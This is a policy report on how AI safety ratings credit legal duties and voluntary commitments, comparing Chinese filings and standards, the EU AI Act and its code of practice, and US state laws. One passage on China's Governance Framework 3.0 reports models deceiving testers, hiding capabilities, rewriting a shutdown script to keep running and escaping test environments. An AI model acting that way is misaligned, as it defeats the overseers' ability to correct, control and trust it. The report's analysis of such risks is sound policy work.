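# Legal Duties and Voluntary Commitments in AI Safety Ratings: How to Credit Each Across Jurisdictions

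## What is being credited when a developer's safety practice is rated?

An AI safety rating is a published comparison in which a non-profit or academic group scores AI developers on how they manage the dangers of their systems. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute issues twice a year, covers nine companies on 37 points, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblowing policies, and a panel of seven outside experts turns the evidence into letter grades. SaferAI, a research non-profit, looks only at documents. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave sixteen companies a yes or a no on 30 points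 taken from the pledges that the White House began collecting in 2023. Stelling and colleagues expect regulators to use ratings to look for gaps in company policies, investors to judge their exposure, businesses that build on a developer's model to see what liabilities they might inherit, and campaigners to find arguments for new rules. Developers also pay attention, particularly where reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators.

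A rating's rubric is the set of written rules for turning evidence into scores. Each item scored is an indicator, and credit is the points or the better grade that a company gets for a piece of evidence. Raters who compare companies from several countries soon find that some carry out a safety practice under a legal duty, meaning a requirement in a statute or regulation, with penalties for breach. Others carry out the same practice under a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that no law compels and no authority can enforce as such. How much credit each should earn depends on what the rater means to reward, for which there are at least four candidates.

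### Duty or promise, compliance, practice, disclosure

Duties and promises are the easiest things for a rater to establish about a company, because the rater needs only the text of a law or a list of signatures. The Future of Life Institute has indicators of this sort, such as whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such evidence shows what a company ought to do, but very little about whether it does it. The French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) were among the sixteen companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that neither had one.

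Compliance means doing what the duty or promise requires. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety policy, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the policy and its implementation are good enough for the risk. They note that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its policy, and that directors and senior managers may not be able to tell either. Occasionally a breach is visible from outside. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (the report that normally accompanies a new model), although its policy promised to share test results. Loose wording, however, makes compliance easy, because a company whose policy says that it "may consider" a pause can hardly fail to comply.

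The quality of a practice is a separate thing to credit, and it is harder to score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria measure whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could earn full marks for promising outside audits and then hire an auditor who lacks the expertise to find anything. The Future of Life Institute tries to get closer to measuring quality by grading risk assessment on tests that companies have implemented, rather than on what they say they will do. It also uses results from safety benchmarks, which outside researchers can run on the model directly.

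Ratings also credit disclosure, meaning whether the company tells the public what it does. Raters tend to get every other kind of evidence through disclosure, so a company that publishes little can lose points in every category. In Wang and colleagues' rubric, a zero means that their search found no sufficient public document from the company. They acknowledge that, apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. The average score for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Some of those eleven probably had poor security, while others may have had good security and sensible reasons not to describe it, and the score cannot distinguish between them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI products that carry out tasks with some independence,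 has the same problem with Chinese developers. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, but the index notes that their compliance may not be public.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga and colleagues, groups its criteria under effectiveness, adherence and assurance, which correspond roughly to quality, compliance and what third parties can confirm. None of the three covers whether a law backs the framework.

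In a hypothetical case, two firms each hire the same laboratory to test a new model, before release, for how much it could help someone make a pathogen. The laboratory puts the same questions to both models, and both firms fix the same faults. Firm A ordered the test because a regulator requires it, and the results go into a confidential file. Firm B ordered it because its own policy promises it, and it publishes a summary. Under a rubric that relies on public documents, Firm B earns credit for the promise, for keeping it, for the test and for the summary, while Firm A may get none, although the two models are equally well tested.

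Most of that gap comes from disclosure. If Firm A published the same summary, a fair rater would have to give the two firms equal marks for the test and for openness. The rater would still have to decide whether Firm B deserves extra credit for choosing to run the test. One can argue that it does because of additionality, the extent to which a company does more than the law requires. Firm B's test, unlike Firm A's, is some evidence of how the firm behaves when nobody compels it. One can also argue the reverse, since Firm B could drop the test next month by editing a web page, while Firm A would risk a penalty.

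### From statute to company policy

These two firms' obligations divide more cleanly into legal duties and voluntary commitments than real obligations usually do. Six kinds of instrument matter for AI developers, and they differ in who writes them, who can enforce them and what happens after a breach.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can enforce it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (the EU's AI Act; California's SB 53) | A legislature | The public authority that the statute names | Fines; in the EU also orders to correct the problem |
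| Regulation (China's rules on generative AI services) | A government agency | Usually the same agency | Penalties under the regulation or the law behind it |
| Recommended standard (China's GB/T series) | A technical standards committee | Nobody directly, but regulators use it to judge compliance with binding rules | No penalty of its own; the company may fail the binding rule |
| Code of practice (the EU's, for general-purpose AI) | Independent experts, with official approval | Nobody, as a code; the European AI Office enforces the duties behind it | The company must prove compliance in some other way or face the statute's penalties |
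| Industry pledge (the Seoul commitments) | Governments and companies, or an industry body | Nobody | Criticism |
| Company policy (a safety framework) | The company | Its own management or board | Whatever the company decides, unless a law makes the policy binding |

The EU calls the AI Act a "regulation", but it belongs in the top row because a legislature passed it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026 by demanding documents, obtaining access to models, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

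Raters can most easily misjudge the middle rows, because companies have strong reasons to follow some texts labelled "voluntary". In China, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, leads on binding rules that require developers to register their models and assess their safety. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk on the work of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, Ng explained that these self-assessments largely followed a technical document from a standards committee, which was then turning it into a national voluntary standard. A developer could ignore the document, but would presumably have had to satisfy the regulator some other way.

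Something similar holds for the EU's code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and the Commission offers them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. A rater who classifies the code as a pledge is therefore only partly right, because the duties it covers are legally binding.

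An industry pledge has no such backing. The British and South Korean governments obtained the Seoul commitments from companies in May 2024, and a Chinese industry alliance issued a separate set that December. Wang and colleagues point out that a company may sign such a pledge and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or do it in a way that nobody can verify, and that often nobody is responsible for checking. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government's announcement but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

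In California, a company's own safety policy, which would otherwise be the weakest instrument, now has legal force. SB 53, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires large developers of the most advanced models to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Breaching its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues caution that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear. A sentence that was a voluntary commitment when the company wrote it can therefore now be part of a legal duty. This also creates an awkward incentive to write vague promises, because precise ones give the state more to enforce.

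### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's document saying which severe risks it tests its models for, what capability thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each threshold is a level of capability at which a model would contribute to one of the risks. If a model reaches it, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or hold the model back until they are ready. One threshold in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

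METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 and found nine recurring elements. All twelve had safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave a timetable for testing and nine stated conditions for halting deployment. Eight stated conditions for halting development, and seven committed to testing in a way that would not underestimate what the model can do. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

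Stelling and colleagues set a more demanding standard, borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their view, a framework should identify risks (including ones nobody has yet listed), analyse and treat them, and say who inside the company decides and who checks. The analysis should start from a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm the company will accept, and should pair each danger signal with a measurable standard for the safeguards used in response. Most existing frameworks lack such a tolerance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that the thresholds are often implicit in the response a company has chosen and do not rest on measured evidence of harm.

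Severe risk means the risk of mass harm from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. The Seoul text, reproduced in the forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, calls for frameworks "focused on severe risks" but doesn't define the term. It leaves each company to set the thresholds at which such risks would be intolerable, with input from its home government where appropriate. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives examples from ministers at the same summit: help with chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight. METR found that the most common concerns in company frameworks were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research.

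The definition matters for scoring because documents with similar titles can cover different things. Cohere's framework, which is on METR's list, deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are serious harms, but the framework covers neither biological weapons nor loss of control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* credits Z.ai with a published safety framework, while the Future of Life Institute says the company has none. They probably differ because the index accepts a wider class of "safety and trust" documents. The 2024 forum post on the Seoul commitments complained that people noticed which companies had a safety plan but paid almost no attention to what the plans contained.

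### Why the question arises now

Chinese developers work under binding rules and publish little. None of the three in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index (DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai) had published a safety framework, and only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. While American and European companies were making voluntary commitments and Chinese companies were filing documents with regulators, a rater could treat the lack of publication as a difference between two systems and make some allowance for it.

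That division is breaking down. The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission says it spent the following year in technical compliance talks with developers, before its enforcement powers began. California's statute is one of several, and the Future of Life Institute now also gives its graders the relevant provisions of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Confidential compliance is also no longer unique to China. Signatories to the EU code supply their frameworks to the AI Office, so a European company could submit a framework and still appear to have none to someone who reads only public documents.

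This changes what an old indicator measures. Publishing a safety framework was voluntary in 2024, but SB 53 now requires it of large Californian developers, so the same points now reward them for obeying the law, even if their frameworks have not changed. A rater who thinks that Chinese companies deserve little credit for doing what the law requires would have to remove those points, and a rater who keeps them would need a reason not to give Chinese companies equivalent credit. One possible reason is that the Chinese duties concern different risks. Ng said in 2024 that regulators in China had so far concentrated on social stability and data security, and that they could apply the same tools to biological weapons if they became worried about them.

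## What does Chinese law require, and which risks does it cover?

China has no general AI statute. A developer's duties come from separate regulations that the Cyberspace Administration has issued with other agencies, and most of them apply only once a product reaches the public. The most important is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven agencies issued on 10 July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. AGORA (2023), an archive of AI laws, has an English text.

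A Chinese company that wants to offer the public on the mainland a chatbot built on its own model has five main sets of duties.

| Duty | Instrument | Authority | What the company submits | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force March 2022 | Cyberspace Administration, national and provincial | Its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report | A filing number and a short published entry |
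| Security assessment and generative AI filing | Interim Measures, in force August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration, national and provincial | An assessment report with evidence, test questions, a keyword list | The service's place on an official list; the model's name and filing number in the product |
| Training-data rules | Interim Measures | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Data checks in the assessment report; explanations to inspectors on request | Nothing about the data itself |
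| Labelling of AI output | Interim Measures; labelling measures, in force September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies | Material on its labelling, along with its filings | The labels |
| Incident reporting | Interim Measures; cybersecurity incident measures, in force November 2025 | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Reports of illegal content, illegal use and serious cyber incidents | Nothing as a rule |

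### The two filings

Algorithm filing is the duty to register certain algorithms, with information about them, with the internet regulator. It comes from the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (English version from Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), which regulators wrote mainly for recommendation systems. The provisions also cover chatbots, because their definition of the technology includes "generative or synthetic" algorithms. A company must file within ten working days of starting the service. If the documents are complete, the regulator then has 30 working days to issue a number, and the only ground for refusal in that article is incomplete documents. On the face of the text, then, a filing number shows that a company submitted a full set of documents, not that anybody judged the algorithm safe. In practice the wait is longer, at two to five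 months or more according to the trade website Tech Jacks Solutions, so officials may well check more than completeness.

The security assessment, which some public generative AI services must pass before launch, goes further. It is based on Article 17 of the Interim Measures. The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final text requires one only for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's periodic notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the filing that goes with the assessment by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months, so the category can't be narrow. Another 955 had used a lighter procedure,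 registration with a provincial office, which is open to products that only call a model already on file.

Our company has trained its own model, so it needs the full filing. Tech Jacks Solutions describes a three-to-six-month review, first by the provincial office and then by the national one, for which the company submits its self-assessment, its list of filtered keywords, its test questions and the rules it gave its data annotators. With two levels of review before launch, the procedure works much more like a licence than its Chinese name, *bei'an* ("putting something on record"), suggests.

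Very little of this becomes public. The regulator publishes a list of services, and each product must show which model it uses and that model's filing number, either prominently or on its details page. Neither the Measures nor the notice provides for publishing the assessment report. Article 19 of the Measures also requires everyone involved in an assessment or inspection to keep the company's commercial secrets confidential. A foreign rater can therefore confirm in a few minutes that a Chinese chatbot has a filing, but will probably never see its test results.

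### Training data, labels and incidents

Under Article 7 of the Measures, developers must take their data and any underlying model from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and work to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. Under Article 8, they must give clear instructions to the annotators who label training data, train them and spot-check their work. Inspectors may ask where the data came from and how the developer labelled it.

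Technical standards, discussed below, set numerical thresholds for these general duties. A company must sample each source before collecting from it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information". It repeats the check after collection. After the company filters the data, people must inspect at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be clean, and software must inspect at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must be clean. These checks cover illegal and offensive content, so a published virology paper that would help someone make a pathogen more transmissible would probably count as clean.

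On labelling, the 2023 Measures refer to earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for synthetic media. The more detailed Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to add labels that users can see or hear and to write a hidden label into the file's metadata. This duty overlaps with the Future of Life Institute's watermarking indicator, so it is an obvious starting point for a rater who wants to credit a Chinese legal duty.

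Incident reporting duties mostly concern content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, remove it, correct the model through retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. If users are doing something illegal with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or cut them off, keep the records and report that too. The Cyberspace Administration's measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, require network operators to report the more serious incidents within four hours at most. Neither text requires a developer to report that a model in testing proved good at designing weapons or tried to get around its operators. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 published practice guidelines on classifying and responding to AI security incidents, but these are only guidance, and according to AI Safety in China, Concordia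 AI's newsletter, they do not explicitly address frontier risks.

### The standard behind the security assessment

Article 17 makes the security assessment compulsory but does not say what a service must do to pass. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) wrote the tests. The first version, TC260-003, came out on 29 February 2024 as "technical documentation", a step below a national standard. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) provides a translation. The successor to TC260-003, GB/T 45654-2025, is a recommended standard that the authorities issued on 25 April 2025 and that took effect on 1 November 2025. The figures below come from a full translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence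 Services* (2026).

Both documents list the same five groups of risks, 31 in all.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, promoting terrorism, obscenity, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
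| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or infrastructure | 20 |

The company first writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, every language the service supports and every kind of output, and refreshes the bank at least once a month. It draws at least 1,000 questions for human graders and at least 1,000 for automatic grading. In each case, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The test applies to the model's output before any filtering.

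Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and the second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and customs, and on gender, age and health. The company draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit is sensible because without it a company could pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything difficult. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 filter keywords and update it weekly.

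The standard covers some ordinary security engineering as well as content. Developers must audit the code and frameworks they use, check the model regularly for backdoors, monitor inputs for attacks, keep training systems separate from the systems that serve users, and repeat the assessment after important updates. A rater could credit several of these requirements under general headings such as security or monitoring.

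The pass mark applies to the whole sample and sets no minimum for each risk, a weakness that matters for ratings. Fifty questions on one risk make up 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank, so a model could fail every question on one of the 31 risks and still pass. A 90% rate may be tolerable for defamation or age discrimination, where one bad answer does limited damage. It would be poorly suited to testing for help with biological weapons, where one useful answer to the wrong person could be enough to cause serious harm.

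The company also designs and scores its own safety assessment, which TC260-003 allowed it to run in-house or through a third party. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. Signing gives these people a reason to take care, though it doesn't make the testing independent. But the 2022 provisions let the authorities assess an algorithm themselves and set deadlines for fixing any problems they find.

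#### How a voluntary text becomes compulsory in effect

No law punishes a company for ignoring GB/T 45654-2025, but a company that wants its filing to succeed has good reason to follow the standard, because the examiner will consult it. The Measures require an assessment, and under TC260-003, filing companies were to carry it out using the methods in that document's ninth chapter and submit the report. TC260-003 was also meant as a reference for regulators judging how safe a service was. The 2025 standard's stated purpose is likewise to support filing, registration and testing.

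Under TC260-003, a company could use measures that differed from the document if it explained them and proved that they achieved the same effect. It could also report that it had failed a requirement and set out a plan for meeting it later, in which case the overall result was "partially met". This makes the standard's effect similar to that of the EU's code of practice. It would be a mistake to treat the Chinese standard as a voluntary commitment, but also to treat every line of it as a legal duty, especially as the 2025 version puts the risk list and the detailed test methods, including the refusal rates, in appendices marked "for reference", although the 90% pass rate is in the main text.

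It is hard to know from outside how strictly officials apply the 2025 standard. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that the more stringent parts are enforceable, given the fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies replace their models. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are among the organisations that wrote the standard, and CSET's earlier translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, lists Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) among the drafters of the 2024 document. All three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index therefore helped write the tests that they or their competitors now take. This is normal for technical standards, and it means the companies cannot plausibly claim to be unaware of the requirements.

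### Who is outside the rules

Article 2 of the Measures excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory may therefore train a model of any capability, study it and use it in its own research without a security assessment under the Measures. This boundary is reasonable for rules about what the public reads, but it is poorly suited to severe risks, because thieves can steal a model's weights before launch and a model could escape its operators' control inside the company that built it.

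The same boundary matters for weights that a Chinese developer publishes abroad. Someone in Berlin who downloads them is not using a service offered to the public in China, so under the wording of the Measures the release needs no assessment. If the developer also runs a chatbot in China on the same model, that chatbot does need one. The downloaded weights then keep part of the benefit, because the 90% test applies to the model's raw output and the company may have trained the model to pass it. But they come without the chatbot's keyword filters, monitoring staff and rule for cutting off persistent offenders, and the regulator lacks leverage over whoever runs the copy. A rater who tests downloaded weights is therefore not testing the service that Chinese officials reviewed. New Chinese export controls on AI drew attention in October 2026, but AI Safety in China concluded that they did not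 mean the end of open-weight release.

If a service provided from outside mainland China breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration have other bodies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

### Penalties

Under Article 21 of the Measures, the authorities punish most breaches under other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws don't specify a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Under the 2022 provisions, a company that fails to complete its algorithm filing first receives a warning. If it refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, the authorities suspend updates to the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan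 (up to about $14,000). A company that uses false documents to obtain a filing loses it and may be fined in the same range.

These sums are far smaller than the fines available under the EU's AI Act. China also has larger fines, but they apply to other conduct. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, allows up to 10 million yuan for the most serious breaches. For a company whose main market is China, suspension is a much stronger deterrent than a fine of 100,000 yuan, because the authorities can take a chatbot offline without going to court first.

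The Cybersecurity Law amendment also added AI to that law for the first time. AI Safety in China read it mainly as a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for developers and does not address the use of AI for cyberattacks.

### How the rules fare against severe risks

A Chinese chatbot that explained how to culture a dangerous pathogen would probably break the rules against "endangering national security", endangering somebody's health or producing other content that the law prohibits. A company preparing for its assessment would therefore want the model to refuse, which gives some incidental protection against misuse. However, the rules contain no test of how much the model could help an expert or a determined beginner, which is the subject of the capability thresholds in company safety frameworks. A model that refuses an obvious question could still help someone who questions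 it patiently for weeks.

GB/T 45654-2025 covers cyberattacks even less. Its audits and backdoor checks protect the service from attackers, but it has no clause on models that write malware. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an English reader can't tell from a title alone which is meant.) As for loss of control, the assessment examines only a model's answers to single questions, so it doesn't cover how the model behaves when it has tools, a long task and a reason to avoid being switched off.

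The 2024 forerunner, TC260-003, did tell providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But this passage was in chapter 4, and the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could complete its report without mentioning these risks. The 2025 standard dropped the passage. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* described even the 2024 document as focused on content safety, or ideological security.

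Chinese officials and their advisers know about the gap. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, compared Chinese safety tests with foreign ones. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT found foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

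CAICT also tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. CAICT rated two of the models high risk and nine medium. The three companies had been operating under the Interim Measures for more than two years, but that had evidently not led them to build strong safeguards against this misuse. The figures do not show whether each model had been through a security assessment.

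### Newer frameworks, benchmarks and plans for a law

In evidence gathered up to June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks. Several documents and plans are relevant to that finding, including some that predate it. The table gives the legal status of each.

| Document or plan | Date | Status | Bearing on severe risks |
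|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | In force January 2026 | Binding, but no new duties for AI developers | None directly |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | In force November 2025 | Recommended | No explicit clause |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Guidance | Concern about loss of control and abuse of open models |
| Industry ministry's safety benchmark | Announced July 2026 | In development, not binding | None among its six stated dimensions |
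| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Loss of control, deception of testers, autonomous cyberattacks |
| Shanghai evaluation standard | 2026 | Draft | No force while a draft |
| Faster AI legislation | Announced November 2026 | Plan | Unknown until there is a text |

The Governance Frameworks, also from TC260, address the risks most fully. Version 2.0 refined the committee's classification of risks and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it might preview later standards and rules.

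Much of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, resembles a Western laboratory's safety framework. Its list of risks includes models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their capabilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that rewrote a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that broke out of a test environment into real systems to score better. It warns that an agent with a legitimate task may start a cyberattack on its own. The preface raises the possibility that self-improving AI systems could escape human control.

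On catastrophic risk, the committee's general principles still call only for "actively studying" guidelines on which people could agree. In a state television interview reported in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (陈, 2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. TC260-003 also began that way and became a national standard in 14 months. Version 3.0 could follow the same path, but the passage on weapons and self-replication in TC260-003 was removed in the process.

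The industry ministry's benchmark looks less promising for severe risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build it in July 2026. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and will test for 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025, which the same centre helped to draft, also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the benchmark will probably test for the listed risks more rigorously, with stress tests and jailbreak attempts, without changing the list.

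The regulator's attention seems to have shifted since Ng's talk in 2024. By September 2026, AI Safety in China was reporting that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. The voluntary commitments that Chinese industry made in December 2024 do not change the legal duties.

A new AI statute could change what Chinese law covers. The State Council first announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but by late 2025 the legislature's plans had become vaguer and the matter no longer seemed urgent. On 3 November 2026, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng, the economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Rules that applied to the whole life cycle would cover development and internal use, which the Interim Measures leave out. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy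 of Social Sciences who led one of the unofficial model laws, wants to go further. According to AI Safety in China, his proposal would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies under strict conditions. When he made the proposal in late 2025, Zhou acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

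## What do European and American rules require, and how voluntary are their voluntary parts?

In China, a developer's duties mostly begin when a service reaches the public, and they mostly concern the content it produces. The EU's AI Act sets duties for the underlying model, and those for the most capable models directly address severe risks. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, but three states have. Europe and the United States also use instruments they call voluntary, though companies are much freer to refuse some than others.

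### The AI Act's duties for models

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, so DeepSeek can have duties under it just as OpenAI does.

Article 53 gives providers of such models four duties. They must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Only the summary has to be public. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

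Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk that the most capable models will do large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society across the EU. The term includes severe risk but is wider. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

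The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would pass that figure in less than twelve days. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model as having systemic risk even if it used less computing power.

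The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) describes the powers that began on 2 August 2026, which include ordering a provider to take a model off the market. Businesses that build on a model can now also complain to the AI Office if its provider's documentation falls short. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

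The EU delayed only part of the AI Act in 2026. The amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which concern particular uses of AI, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Wilson Sonsini points out that the Omnibus did not move the start of enforcement against model providers.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. A company can now earn points in any rating with a watermarking indicator by obeying the law, as it can under China's labelling measures.

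### What the code of practice adds

The Act states the duties for the most capable models in a few lines. The code's Safety and Security chapter expands them into ten commitments, which roughly follow a model's life cycle.

A signatory first writes a framework, which must explain when during development the company will test the model, what risk tiers it uses, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and when it expects its models to reach a higher tier. The company has four weeks from notifying the Commission about the model to confirm the framework, then has another five business days to give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy. After that, it reviews the framework at least once a year.

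This is close to what the larger developers were already writing in their own policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the chapter and secondarily on METR's comparison of existing company policies. The chapter and those policies evidently overlap enough for one document to fit both.

Every signatory must next identify the risks its model might pose. It must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people, and look for other systemic risks. It must then write scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm.

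The company then evaluates the model against those scenarios. Its testers must draw out as much of the model's capability as a skilled misuser could, for example by giving the model tools or training it further. The company uses the results to help estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Unlike the Chinese security assessment, the code lets the company define its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must take appropriate measures, which may mean restricting the model or not releasing it.

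Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the company has searched properly for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while the profession is small, but both exceptions mean that a rater cannot assume every signatory's model has had an outside test.

The company sends the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model, with the test results, the safeguards, the reasons for judging the risk acceptable and the reports of any outside evaluators. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report and the office agrees that the company is acting in good faith.

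After release, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. Once a company learns of the incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

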